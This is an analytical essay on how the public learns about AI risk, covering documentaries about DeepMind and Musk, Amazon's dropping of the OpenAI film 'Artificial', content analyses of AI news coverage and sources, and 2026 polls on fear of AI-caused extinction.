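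At the end of the film, Roher and Tyrell ask viewers what people are going to do about AI. According to Tallerico, they answer that the only way to improve the odds is to talk about all of it, and that people should make those in power prioritize equal access and safeguards. Their answer could raise awareness and perhaps put pressure on politicians, but it doesn't identify a specific decision that viewers could influence.

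Because *You Can See Everything* set its 13-year record in October, *The AI Doc* must have earned less than $15 million in its opening weekend in March, from fewer than about 1.25 million viewers. More people may have watched it later at home. Focus belongs to Universal, whose films usually move to the streaming service Peacock some months after their cinema release, but Peacock seldom publishes viewing figures for individual titles.

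### Films made with their subjects' help

The American director Greg Kohs had far closer access to DeepMind than Roher had to any lab. For *AlphaGo* (2017), he filmed DeepMind's team before and during the match against Lee Sedol, including the fourth game, when the programmers watched their program go wrong. For *The Thinking Game* (2024), he followed Hassabis and his colleagues for about five years, up to their success with AlphaFold. DeepMind's staff let him film them while they still didn't know whether their projects would work, and no journalist could have reconstructed those scenes as well afterwards.

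DeepMind also helped distribute the films. *AlphaGo* premiered at the Tribeca festival in New York, had a small cinema release and went to Netflix. DeepMind made it free on YouTube in March 2020, and it has since passed 30 million views there. *The Thinking Game* also premiered at Tribeca, but it became widely known only when DeepMind made it free on YouTube in November 2025. It passed 100 million views within weeks. Kohs's company, Reel As Dirt, helped produce both films. The share of the cost that Google or DeepMind paid does not seem to be public.

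Google owns both DeepMind and YouTube, so it needed no outside distributor for *The Thinking Game* and did not have to sell tickets. This was a large advantage over Roher, who needed Focus to distribute his film. But YouTube views are not equivalent to ticket sales, because a company can pay YouTube to promote a video, and YouTube can count a view when someone watches 30 seconds of a longer advertisement. If 5% of the film's first 100 million views came from people who watched to the end, that would still be 5 million people, four times the opening-weekend audience of *You Can See Everything*.

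Even if Kohs had complete editorial freedom, his films would still be a biased sample of what happened at DeepMind. The company would have been less likely to let him keep filming, or to give the films away, if he had focused on the ethics board, whose membership Google never disclosed. Viewers can learn a good deal from the films about how scientists work, but they are unlikely to learn what Hassabis and Page argued about.

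Musk helped *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) more directly. Its director, Chris Paine, had already featured him in *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011). In the new film, Musk warns that an AI could become an immortal dictator, and that a company or small group that built a godlike superintelligence could take over the world. When Paine released the film online in April 2018, Musk reportedly paid to make it free to stream for a weekend and recommended it to his more than 20 million Twitter followers. There seems to be no audited count of viewers and little public information about who financed the film.

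Musk had left OpenAI's board only two months before that weekend, after failing to win control of the company. His warning about small groups may have been sincere, and he had good reason to know how such a group behaves. But the emails about his bid for control stayed private for another six years, so neither Paine nor his viewers could compare them with his warning.

### Why Amazon dropped *Artificial*

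*Artificial* is the first big-budget drama about OpenAI. Luca Guadagnino directed it from a script by Simon Rich, with Andrew Garfield as Altman and Ike Barinholtz as Musk. The film follows Ilya Sutskever, whom Yura Borisov plays as an idealist, through the company's rise and the days in November 2023 when its board fired Altman and took him back. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Amazon MGM Studios was rushing the project into production. Guadagnino shot it that summer in San Francisco and Italy for about $40 million.

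In late February 2026, with *Artificial* nearly finished, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It would pay $15 billion at once and the rest when OpenAI met certain conditions, reportedly including a stock-market listing. *'Bruising' film about OpenAI picked up by indie studio after Amazon snub* (Hajdari, 2026) adds that the deal raised OpenAI's agreement to buy cloud computing from Amazon to roughly $138 billion. Amazon later postponed the film to early 2027 and a few weeks after that, on 19 June, announced that it would not release it.

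In a statement, Amazon praised Guadagnino and said the film would "be better served if it were released by a different studio", but did not explain why. According to TheWrap, an entertainment news site, Amazon denied that the film's subject or tone was a reason.

The other explanations come mostly from unnamed people. Siegler's *Amazon Meddles* quotes Matt Belloni of the newsletter company Puck at length. A source familiar with Amazon's reasoning told Belloni that the finished film was markedly darker than the script and Guadagnino's pitch. In this account, Mike Hopkins, the head of Amazon MGM, watched a cut and decided to drop the film. This contradicts Amazon's denial, since a darker film has a different tone.

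Amazon also had ordinary commercial reasons to hesitate. Dark Horizons' *More Details On NEON's "Artificial" Deal* summarises a Vulture report that the production had gone over budget and needed extensive reshoots, and that one executive thought it "more of a streaming movie than a theatrical play". Guadagnino's previous film for Amazon, *After the Hunt*, had done badly. However, *Variety*'s sources said that test screenings went very well and that Amazon had read all the early versions of the script. Amazon must therefore have expected the film, a satire about OpenAI, to make fun of the company's chief executive.

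Siegler, a technology writer, thinks the cause is obvious even though nobody will say it. He compares a film worth about $50 million with a deal worth $50 billion and concludes, "It's just math." The comparison is a little careless, because the $50 billion is what Amazon pays OpenAI, not what it would lose by releasing the film. The $138 billion cloud contract is a better measure. If executives believed the film put even 0.03% of that at risk, the expected loss in sales would be as large as the film's whole budget. Amazon had also become a part-owner of OpenAI, so anything that hurt OpenAI's reputation before its stock-market listing could cost Amazon money.

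That is a strong motive, but it doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. OpenAI had already signed the contract and was unlikely to abandon it over a film. Amazon also kept *Artificial* on its schedule for almost four months after the deal, which is odd if the deal alone led Amazon to drop it. A defender of Siegler's view could answer that Amazon had no urgent reason to act until Hopkins saw how unflattering the film was. In that case, the tone and the investment would both have contributed, and Amazon might have released an equally dark film about a company in which it had no stake.

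Altman denied any involvement on 5 October, the day of the premiere. "I never spoke to Jeff Bezos about it," he said of Amazon's founder (Welch, 2026, *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision*). Nobody has produced evidence against him. His denial doesn't rule out that someone else at OpenAI raised the subject with Amazon, but nobody needed to. Hopkins could work out that his employer's new partner would dislike the film, just as Bachrach and Baratz's professor could guess how his colleagues would react. A decision made that way involves no threatening phone call that a reporter could discover. Internal emails might show what worried Amazon's executives, but no lawsuit has forced the company to hand any over.

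Guadagnino said little about the cause and showed no surprise. On Italian television he called the decision an example of "industrial policies that are certainly not new", as quoted in Dark Horizons' *Guadagnino Not Surprised By “Artificial” Dump*. He recalled that the American network CBS had cancelled *The Reagans*, a 2003 mini-series about Ronald Reagan, after conservatives objected. Showtime, a smaller channel, showed it instead.

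### The search for another distributor

Netflix, Focus and Clockwork, a Warner Bros. label, all declined to buy *Artificial*. A24 watched it but never confirmed any interest. Hajdari points out that A24's backers include Thrive Capital, one of the largest investors in OpenAI.

Focus is the most interesting of these because it had released *The AI Doc* less than three months earlier, so it is unlikely to have objected to AI as a subject. It may have been wary of a film that mocks a living executive, or it may have doubted that enough people would buy tickets. Focus declined to comment. One potential buyer told Belloni that the film was "dark" and "grim". If companies with no known stake in OpenAI also turned it down, Amazon's reasons could have been commercial, although a film is harder to sell after its own studio has abandoned it.

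Neon, the independent distributor of *Parasite* and *Anora*, announced on 30 June that it had bought the worldwide rights to *Artificial*. It did not tell AP (2026) what it had paid. Dark Horizons' *NEON Acquires Guadagnino's AI-Themed "Artificial"* notes that Belloni reported an offer of more than $20 million, which would be Neon's most expensive purchase. The gossip site Page Six then claimed that Neon had paid nothing in advance and would cover only about $20 million of marketing and distribution, but also quoted a source who disputed this. Both reports may describe the same $20 million. The difference matters for judging Amazon's motives, because a studio that gives away a $40 million film must either expect very little from it or badly want to be rid of it.

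If anyone at Amazon hoped to keep *Artificial* from the public by giving it up, the decision had the opposite effect. Amazon had planned to release the film in early 2027, but Americans will be able to see it sooner because Neon moved the release forward to compete for the Oscars. They are also more likely to have heard of it, since Amazon's decision was in the news for weeks.

### Festival reviews and the Christmas release

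Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026, and the London festival showed it soon afterwards. Most early reviews were good. *Variety* thought it might be Guadagnino's best work in ten years, according to Sky TG24's *Artificial di Luca Guadagnino conquista la critica al debutto a NY* (2026). Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, found it compelling for the characters' ambition, fear and desire for control rather than for the technology. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) was less enthusiastic, with "Doesn't Make a Bigger Splash" in its headline, a pun on the title of an earlier Guadagnino film.

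Critics disagreed about which film *Artificial* most resembles. Many chose *The Social Network*, the 2010 drama about Facebook, in which Garfield also appeared. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, likened it more to *The Wolf of Wall Street*, but with the "dirtbag party boy" in charge of humanity's future instead of a crooked brokerage. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) gave the film a B and compared Garfield's Altman to a manipulative Bond villain.

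Viewers should be careful about treating that portrait as history. Several witnesses at the trial questioned Altman's truthfulness, so there is some basis for showing him as manipulative, but no testimony established that he had a Bond villain's plan to dominate the world. Rich also had to invent private conversations that nobody recorded, and a cinema audience cannot tell the invented lines from real ones. People may remember the most quotable scenes whether or not they happened, as with Isaacson's version of the quarrel between Musk and Page.

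*Artificial* has uncertain prospects in cinemas. *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's new film about Facebook, opened in October with only $5.5 million, a quarter of what *The Social Network* took in its first weekend. Chitwood (2026), in *Does 'The Social Reckoning' Bomb Spell Trouble for 'Artificial,' 'Musk'*, suggests that people may be tired of stories about technology billionaires. Poor quality is at least as good an explanation, because only 55% of reviews were positive and opening-night audiences gave the film a B-minus, whereas critics loved *The Social Network*. *Artificial* will be a better test of whether people are tired of these stories because its reviews are stronger. Neon released a new trailer in November, and the film opens in the United States on Christmas Day, one of the busiest times of the year for cinemas (Heath, 2026, *New 'Artificial' trailer*).

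## Whose voices news coverage carries: content analyses

People come across AI in the news far more often than in the cinema. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found 1.2 million English-language articles that mentioned AI or a related term, published online in 30 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. That is too many to read, so researchers take a sample and count what is in it.

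### How researchers count

Researchers begin a content analysis by deciding which articles to include. A keyword search for "AI" also returns stories about Air India, so they filter the results, for instance by keeping only articles with AI in the title or first paragraph. They then write a coding scheme, a list of questions with fixed answers, such as whether an article gives more weight to benefits or drawbacks. Coders answer these questions for every article.

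If two coders often give different answers, the results depend on who did the reading. Researchers therefore have people code some of the same articles separately, and often compare their answers with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.8. Suppose two coders each decide that 5 of 100 articles mention human extinction, but only 2 of their choices are the same. They agree on 94 of the 100 articles, but their alpha is only about 0.37 because 92 of those 94 are articles that neither coder thought mentioned extinction.

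In the larger recent studies, a language model does most of the coding after people have tested it on a small sample. Allaham and colleagues cut their 1.2 million articles to 42,853 from national news outlets, partly because paywalls and dead links blocked some downloads. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then picked out 16,312 articles that described at least one harm from AI. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms into categories by hand and agreed closely (alpha of 0.97). GPT-4o sorted the same harms much less reliably. The team kept only the six of its twelve categories in which the model found at least 70% of the harms that the humans had put there.

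Even a perfect count leaves out the readers, since an article that nobody opened counts as much as one that a million people read.

### Who gets quoted

The best-known finding about sources comes from a British study published in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream outlets. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources, almost twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other company initiatives, and 12% mentioned Musk, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018).

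The academics often had ties to industry too. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted mentions in 114 major news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. In each country, ten scholars received at least 70% of the mentions and more than half received none. The 16% of scholars with industry affiliations received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations.

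Journalists gave the researchers practical reasons for this. They said reporters on deadline go back to people who speak well, and some reuse quotations from other outlets. One estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Companies had also been hiring well-known academics, so some people may have got their company jobs because they were already famous. Bennett's indexing theory would predict a similar reliance on powerful people, but deadlines and busy press offices could produce it on their own.

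In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined the New York Times from January to March 2024. Of the people it quoted on AI, 67% worked in commercial technology, and the other 33% came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned were from civil society organisations. Barakat also noted that reporters called people from companies "AI experts" but described a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert".

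The apparent doubling of industry's share between 2018 and 2024 may reflect differences between the two studies. Brennen and Nielsen counted unique sources in six British outlets, whereas Barakat counted the people quoted in one American newspaper, during three months in which Musk sued OpenAI. Stories about a dispute between technology companies naturally quote people who work for them. Frequent quotation is also weak evidence of deference, since the Times was itself suing OpenAI over copyright.

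Company news was prominent in Brazil too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) used software to group 3,560 articles by the words they had in common. The articles came from 13 popular outlets and were published between July 2023 and February 2024. The largest group, with 1,089 articles, was about AI at work, and another 632 articles covered new products and how to use them. A separate group of 143 articles covered Altman's firing and return, compared with 86 articles about AI in healthcare.

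Executives also write for the public directly. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence, for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. For example, a sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind would count as both a claim that technology drives progress and a utopian prediction. The executives differed widely in how much of this trust they expressed. After ChatGPT's release, these differences grew, and their trust in technology generally increased. A common tactic was to acknowledge a risk just before proposing more technology as the remedy.

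Fourteen texts are too few to measure a trend precisely, and another reader might code some sentences differently. Still, the tactic resembles the reasoning that led Musk, Altman and Amodei to help found AI companies.

### Which dangers the articles describe

Allaham and colleagues' final sample of articles about harm came from 27 countries. It shows how often each kind of danger appeared:

| Risk category | Share of articles | Examples |
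|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | sexual deepfakes, advice on building weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | energy and water use |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several harms. Existential risk came fifth of the six, in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the team had downloaded. Allaham and colleagues concluded that news organisations were more concerned with harms people could already see than with what public figures say about superintelligence.

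The ranking seems right for the outlets the researchers studied, but those did not include newspapers behind strict paywalls or any non-English outlets. It also depends on how the researchers drew the categories. For instance, they put economic harm and political deception together under "societal", which helped make that category so large.

More seriously, the six categories they dropped included "structure and power", which GPT-4o handled poorly. The published ranking therefore can't show how often reporters asked who should control AI, the question that matters most for the theory of non-decisions.

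Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of articles from left-leaning ones. In Oceania, the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1%, but the sample contained few articles from those outlets.

In a second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared outlets' politics more closely. They collected 12,385 articles about harm, published in the same months, from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o sorted the harms into the seven risk categories of a catalogue compiled at MIT. Measured against human coding, its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses or mislabels harms, was 0.90, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study.

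The team then compared 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use of AI appeared in 43.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 36.2% in left-leaning ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 24.9% in left-leaning ones. On this topic, right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots skewed against conservatives, while left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage software that turned down people of colour and about a pregnant woman wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 36.7% in left-leaning ones.

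The MIT catalogue has no category for extinction and puts it with ordinary malfunctions under safety failures. In covering safety failures, left-leaning outlets tended to write about ChatGPT's weak guardrails, and right-leaning ones about catastrophe and loss of control. The researchers gave examples of this difference but did not measure it. Nor does it independently confirm the gap between 9.1% and 6.8%, because they drew both samples from the same database.

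### Hopeful, fearful or dramatic

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, tested the common complaint that reporters hype AI. Three graduate students coded 208 articles on 40 variables, with reliability alphas generally above 0.80. The sample had 60 articles from the New York Times, 48 from the Washington Post and 100 from the Wall Street Journal, all published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

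Most of the articles contained neither hype (grand promises of a revolution) nor complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises, though such complaints were more common than hype. More than half mentioned technical shortcomings, but only five mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

Despite this cautious language, benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, while costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The difference is largely due to the Wall Street Journal, which supplied nearly half the sample and favoured benefits by 58% to 27%. In the other two papers, costs outweighed benefits more often than the reverse. If each newspaper had counted equally, the overall figures would have been about 42% and 40%.

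Tone varied even more with who was quoted. Benefits dominated 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, and 12% of those that quoted nobody with one. Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which emphasised drawbacks. The topic of an article may explain both its sources and its tone, since a reporter writing about a product launch will ring the company, and one looking into a scandal will ring the company's critics.

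*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. The study used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to identify the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI and classify its tone as positive, neutral or negative. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed and scepticism, and less often about progress or cooperation.

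Piper and Pearman then did the same for 4,000 articles on other subjects. An estimated 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative more often, at 40.8%. After they adjusted for tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

That adjustment may remove too much. When an article is negative because its writer is worried about AI, adjusting for negativity also removes some of the worry. Coverage elsewhere is also not a neutral standard, since news organisations in China work under state censorship. The study's best evidence is the simpler comparison between coverage of AI and of other subjects within North America, which gives no sign that reporters there were especially negative about AI.

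João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. They argue that reporters presented AI as a drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power, often comparing it to nuclear weapons or climate change. All three newspapers presented AI's arrival as inevitable but its course as still open.

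Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance". His conclusion is an interpretation rather than a count, and someone who thinks AI is hard to stop may find the coverage accurate. But a scale from positive to negative would miss the pattern he identifies, because a frightening article can still present AI as inevitable.

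### Why both complaints find support

Researchers can find evidence both that the press repeats industry hype and that it is cautious. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* takes the first view, partly because a review of 30 earlier studies found largely positive evaluations of AI and an emphasis on economics. Nielsen also mentions the opposite complaint from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, about an "AI panic" in which journalists play up the risk of extinction.

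Content analyses disagree partly because they cover different years, so conflicting findings can both be accurate. Much of the older research predates ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. After the launch, media attention rose tenfold, writers linked AI more closely with danger, and experts and political leaders became more central to the coverage.

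The choice of outlets also affects the results. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded sites that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, while Vicsek and colleagues studied only expensive newspapers. Sampling only the Wall Street Journal would have made the American press look much more favorable to AI than sampling only the Washington Post.

The same articles can support both complaints if researchers measure different things. About three quarters of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample quoted someone from a company, so the coverage looks heavily dependent on industry when judged by its sources, though its language looks sober. Coverage can also become more dependent on industry and more fearful at the same time, as when it quotes Altman, an industry source, warning of extinction.

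### Whether talk of extinction serves the industry

Some critics think executives give such warnings because doing so is good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, American cigarette executives agreed to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a new way to avoid regulation, by talking about possible future catastrophes, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small, and by suggesting that only the makers of AI can control it.

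Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and some other executives signed the open letter asking for a pause, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and Amodei had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Earlier official documents on AI risks, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, had not mentioned the collapse of society. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in secret. He thinks they probably noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

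Musk, who was already setting up xAI when he signed the letter, is a good example for Kayser-Bril's argument. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign it, and many academics did, including Bengio and Russell. The European Union also adopted the AI Act in 2024, with extra duties for companies whose models could pose "systemic" risks. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the law a few months after her speech. The Commission formally proposed delaying and loosening parts of it in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

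Many people who warn about extinction have nothing obvious to gain from the labs' success. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about it before OpenAI existed, Hinton gave up a job at Google to do so, and the halt Yudkowsky wants would end the frontier labs' main business. Several AI companies also opposed California's SB 1047, which is hard to explain if talk of catastrophe reliably protects them from regulation.

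Kayser-Bril's comparison with nuclear power also supports the opposing view. He points out that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. It presumably did so because frightened people demand strict rules, so an AI executive who talks about extinction is taking a risk that most industries avoid.

None of this clears the executives, because a company can repeat Bengio's warning while lobbying for weak rules, even if Bengio himself is entirely sincere. The most plausible charge is that some firms have made use of a fear they did not invent. Pérez-Urbina's finding that executives often mention a risk just before offering a technological remedy fits that charge fairly well.

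Topic counts partly show how well such a strategy could have worked. In the 27-country sample, privacy appeared in 13.6% of the articles and discrimination in 13.0%, each nearly twice the share for existential risk. If companies hoped to drive those subjects out of the news, they mostly failed. But an average over almost three years could hide a brief shift in coverage in spring 2023, when European politicians were settling the AI Act. The companies may have cared more about those politicians than about newspaper readers. Only experiments can settle whether stories about extinction make readers care less about present harms.

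An executive who asks for voluntary rules and a researcher who asks for a worldwide halt both count towards the 7.2%, so a better test of the charge would record who raises the danger in each article and what that person wants done about it.

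## What the public knows and fears: surveys

Content analysis can show how often journalists mention extinction, but not whether readers remember it. Pollsters can ask people directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2026, American polls about roughly the same danger produced figures from 27% to 73%.

### How many people name AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, has tracked unprompted awareness of AI as an extinction risk in the United States since December 2022. It asks adults to list three events, in order of probability, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but someone who writes only "technology" does not. Each survey had 300 participants from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

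With samples this small, chance can move the results by several points. If a share p of n randomly chosen people give an answer, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

and in about 95 of 100 such surveys the true figure for the whole population will be within that distance of p. For p = 0.34 and n = 300 the margin is 0.054, so 34% is accurate to about 5 points either way. To find the margin for a change between two surveys, square both margins, add them and take the square root. This gives the following results, in rounded percentage points:

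| Survey | Named AI | Change since previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% ± 3 | |
| April 2023 | 12% ± 4 | +5 ± 5 |
| April 2024 | 15% ± 4 | +3 ± 5 |
| December 2025 | 24% ± 5 | +9 ± 6 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% ± 5 | +10 ± 7 |

The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance. The latest rise is probably real, but it might be as small as 3 points or as large as 17. Chance cannot plausibly explain the total increase since 2022, which is 27 points, give or take 6. The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness grew faster in 2026 than in the two years before. The surveys did measure faster growth, but the difference could be due to chance.

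The formula also assumes a random sample, but people who sign up to take surveys online are not a random sample and probably know more about AI than average. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from that June and July, found that 91% of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of people who had not used it in the past month. The true American figure is therefore probably below 34%. The upward trend is still informative if the panel's bias stays the same from year to year. But Prolific also recruits people to train and test AI models, so its members may have learned about AI faster than the general public.

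The Observatory calls the method rough. Some participants contradict themselves or don't take every question seriously, and its author does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 results objected that people may know the argument about AI and still think three other dangers are more likely. The author replied that this would have little effect, because few people seriously fear three other causes of extinction.

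A larger British survey suggests that the reader was right. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put nearly the same question to 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024. It also used Prolific, but weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, region, vote and other characteristics. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). Only 9% named AI. Most people filled all three answer spaces, so naming AI usually meant leaving out another risk.

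Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, tended to name AI most often, although the party's manifesto had not mentioned it. Rethink Priorities suspects that these voters had room for AI among their limited number of answers because they were much less likely to name climate change. If so, AI's share could also rise because people stop worrying about pandemics, even if they learn nothing new about AI.

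People are more likely to choose AI as a possible cause of extinction when they see it on a list. When the pollster YouGov gave Britons such a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. Climate change was picked by 38%, a smaller share than named it unprompted, partly because most people picked two items from the list instead of three. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find the idea plausible once they see it, or that they may have thought of it but feared looking silly.

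### Concern in autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in September 2026. That month, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and a researcher left Anthropic because he feared AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The survival question did not specify how AI would pose the threat, so some of the 73% may have been thinking of people misusing it, such as terrorists using a chatbot. The lab leaders' dispute is mostly about systems that nobody can control, and the 73% figure doesn't show how many people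 share that fear.

Most Americans polled by CBS News worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to its report *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September. An Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September covered the risks of AI more generally. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

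In October the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Unlike YouGov, whose panelists volunteer, NORC recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, so its results are somewhat better evidence about the whole country.

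Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even so, many think the leaders' warnings are sincere, according to a Politico poll reported in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll, conducted online on 13–15 September, surveyed 2,064 adults. About half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, a view close to Kayser-Bril's suspicion that talk of extinction serves the industry.

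The answers a poll offered affected how many people seemed to want a halt. Politico's poll offered two options, and 48% said that AI was already good enough and that development should pause, compared with 31% who wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore each accurately quote a poll that helped their case.

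### Why 34% and 73% do not conflict

Polls about the end of humanity show the effect of wording even more clearly. Besides Quinnipiac, Politico and the Observatory, two other pollsters asked about it earlier in 2026. In March, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Between 29 May and 3 June, the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters how likely they thought extinction from AI was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

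| Source | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | AI is among the three most probable causes of extinction (unprompted) | 34% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Anadolu Agency | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

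Some of the differences may be due to timing, since the polls behind the two highest figures came after the summer's news. But the questions also set very different standards. The Observatory's 34% includes only people who thought of AI without prompting and ranked it above almost every other danger, while Quinnipiac's 73% includes anyone at least somewhat concerned about a possibility the interviewer had just mentioned. Someone who lists nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as the most likely causes of extinction, but is also somewhat concerned about AI, would count in Quinnipiac's figure and not in the Observatory's.

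If both figures held nationally and everyone who named AI was also concerned about it, 39% of Americans would be concerned about AI but not name it unprompted.

Jain found an even larger gap between worry and political priorities. Before the summer, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't make AI a priority, only about 2% did both. So roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction was likely made AI a priority, hardly more than among voters in general.

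Some of these voters may have barely thought about their answer, or expected extinction only in the distant future. Others may think they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about killer machines, and told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Downs would have considered this attitude reasonable for one voter among many millions.

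### What AI researchers say

A survey of AI researchers at first seems to contradict the public's fears. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% mentioned existential risk. Karanam presents this result as a corrective to media hype and concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction.

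The result is good evidence about researchers' main worries but weak evidence that they think extinction unlikely, because the question invites people to name only their greatest worry. Karanam then sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, so every category was bound to be small. The most common, malicious use, had 10.6%. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories from existential risk. The four add up to about 10%, though this may count some people twice.

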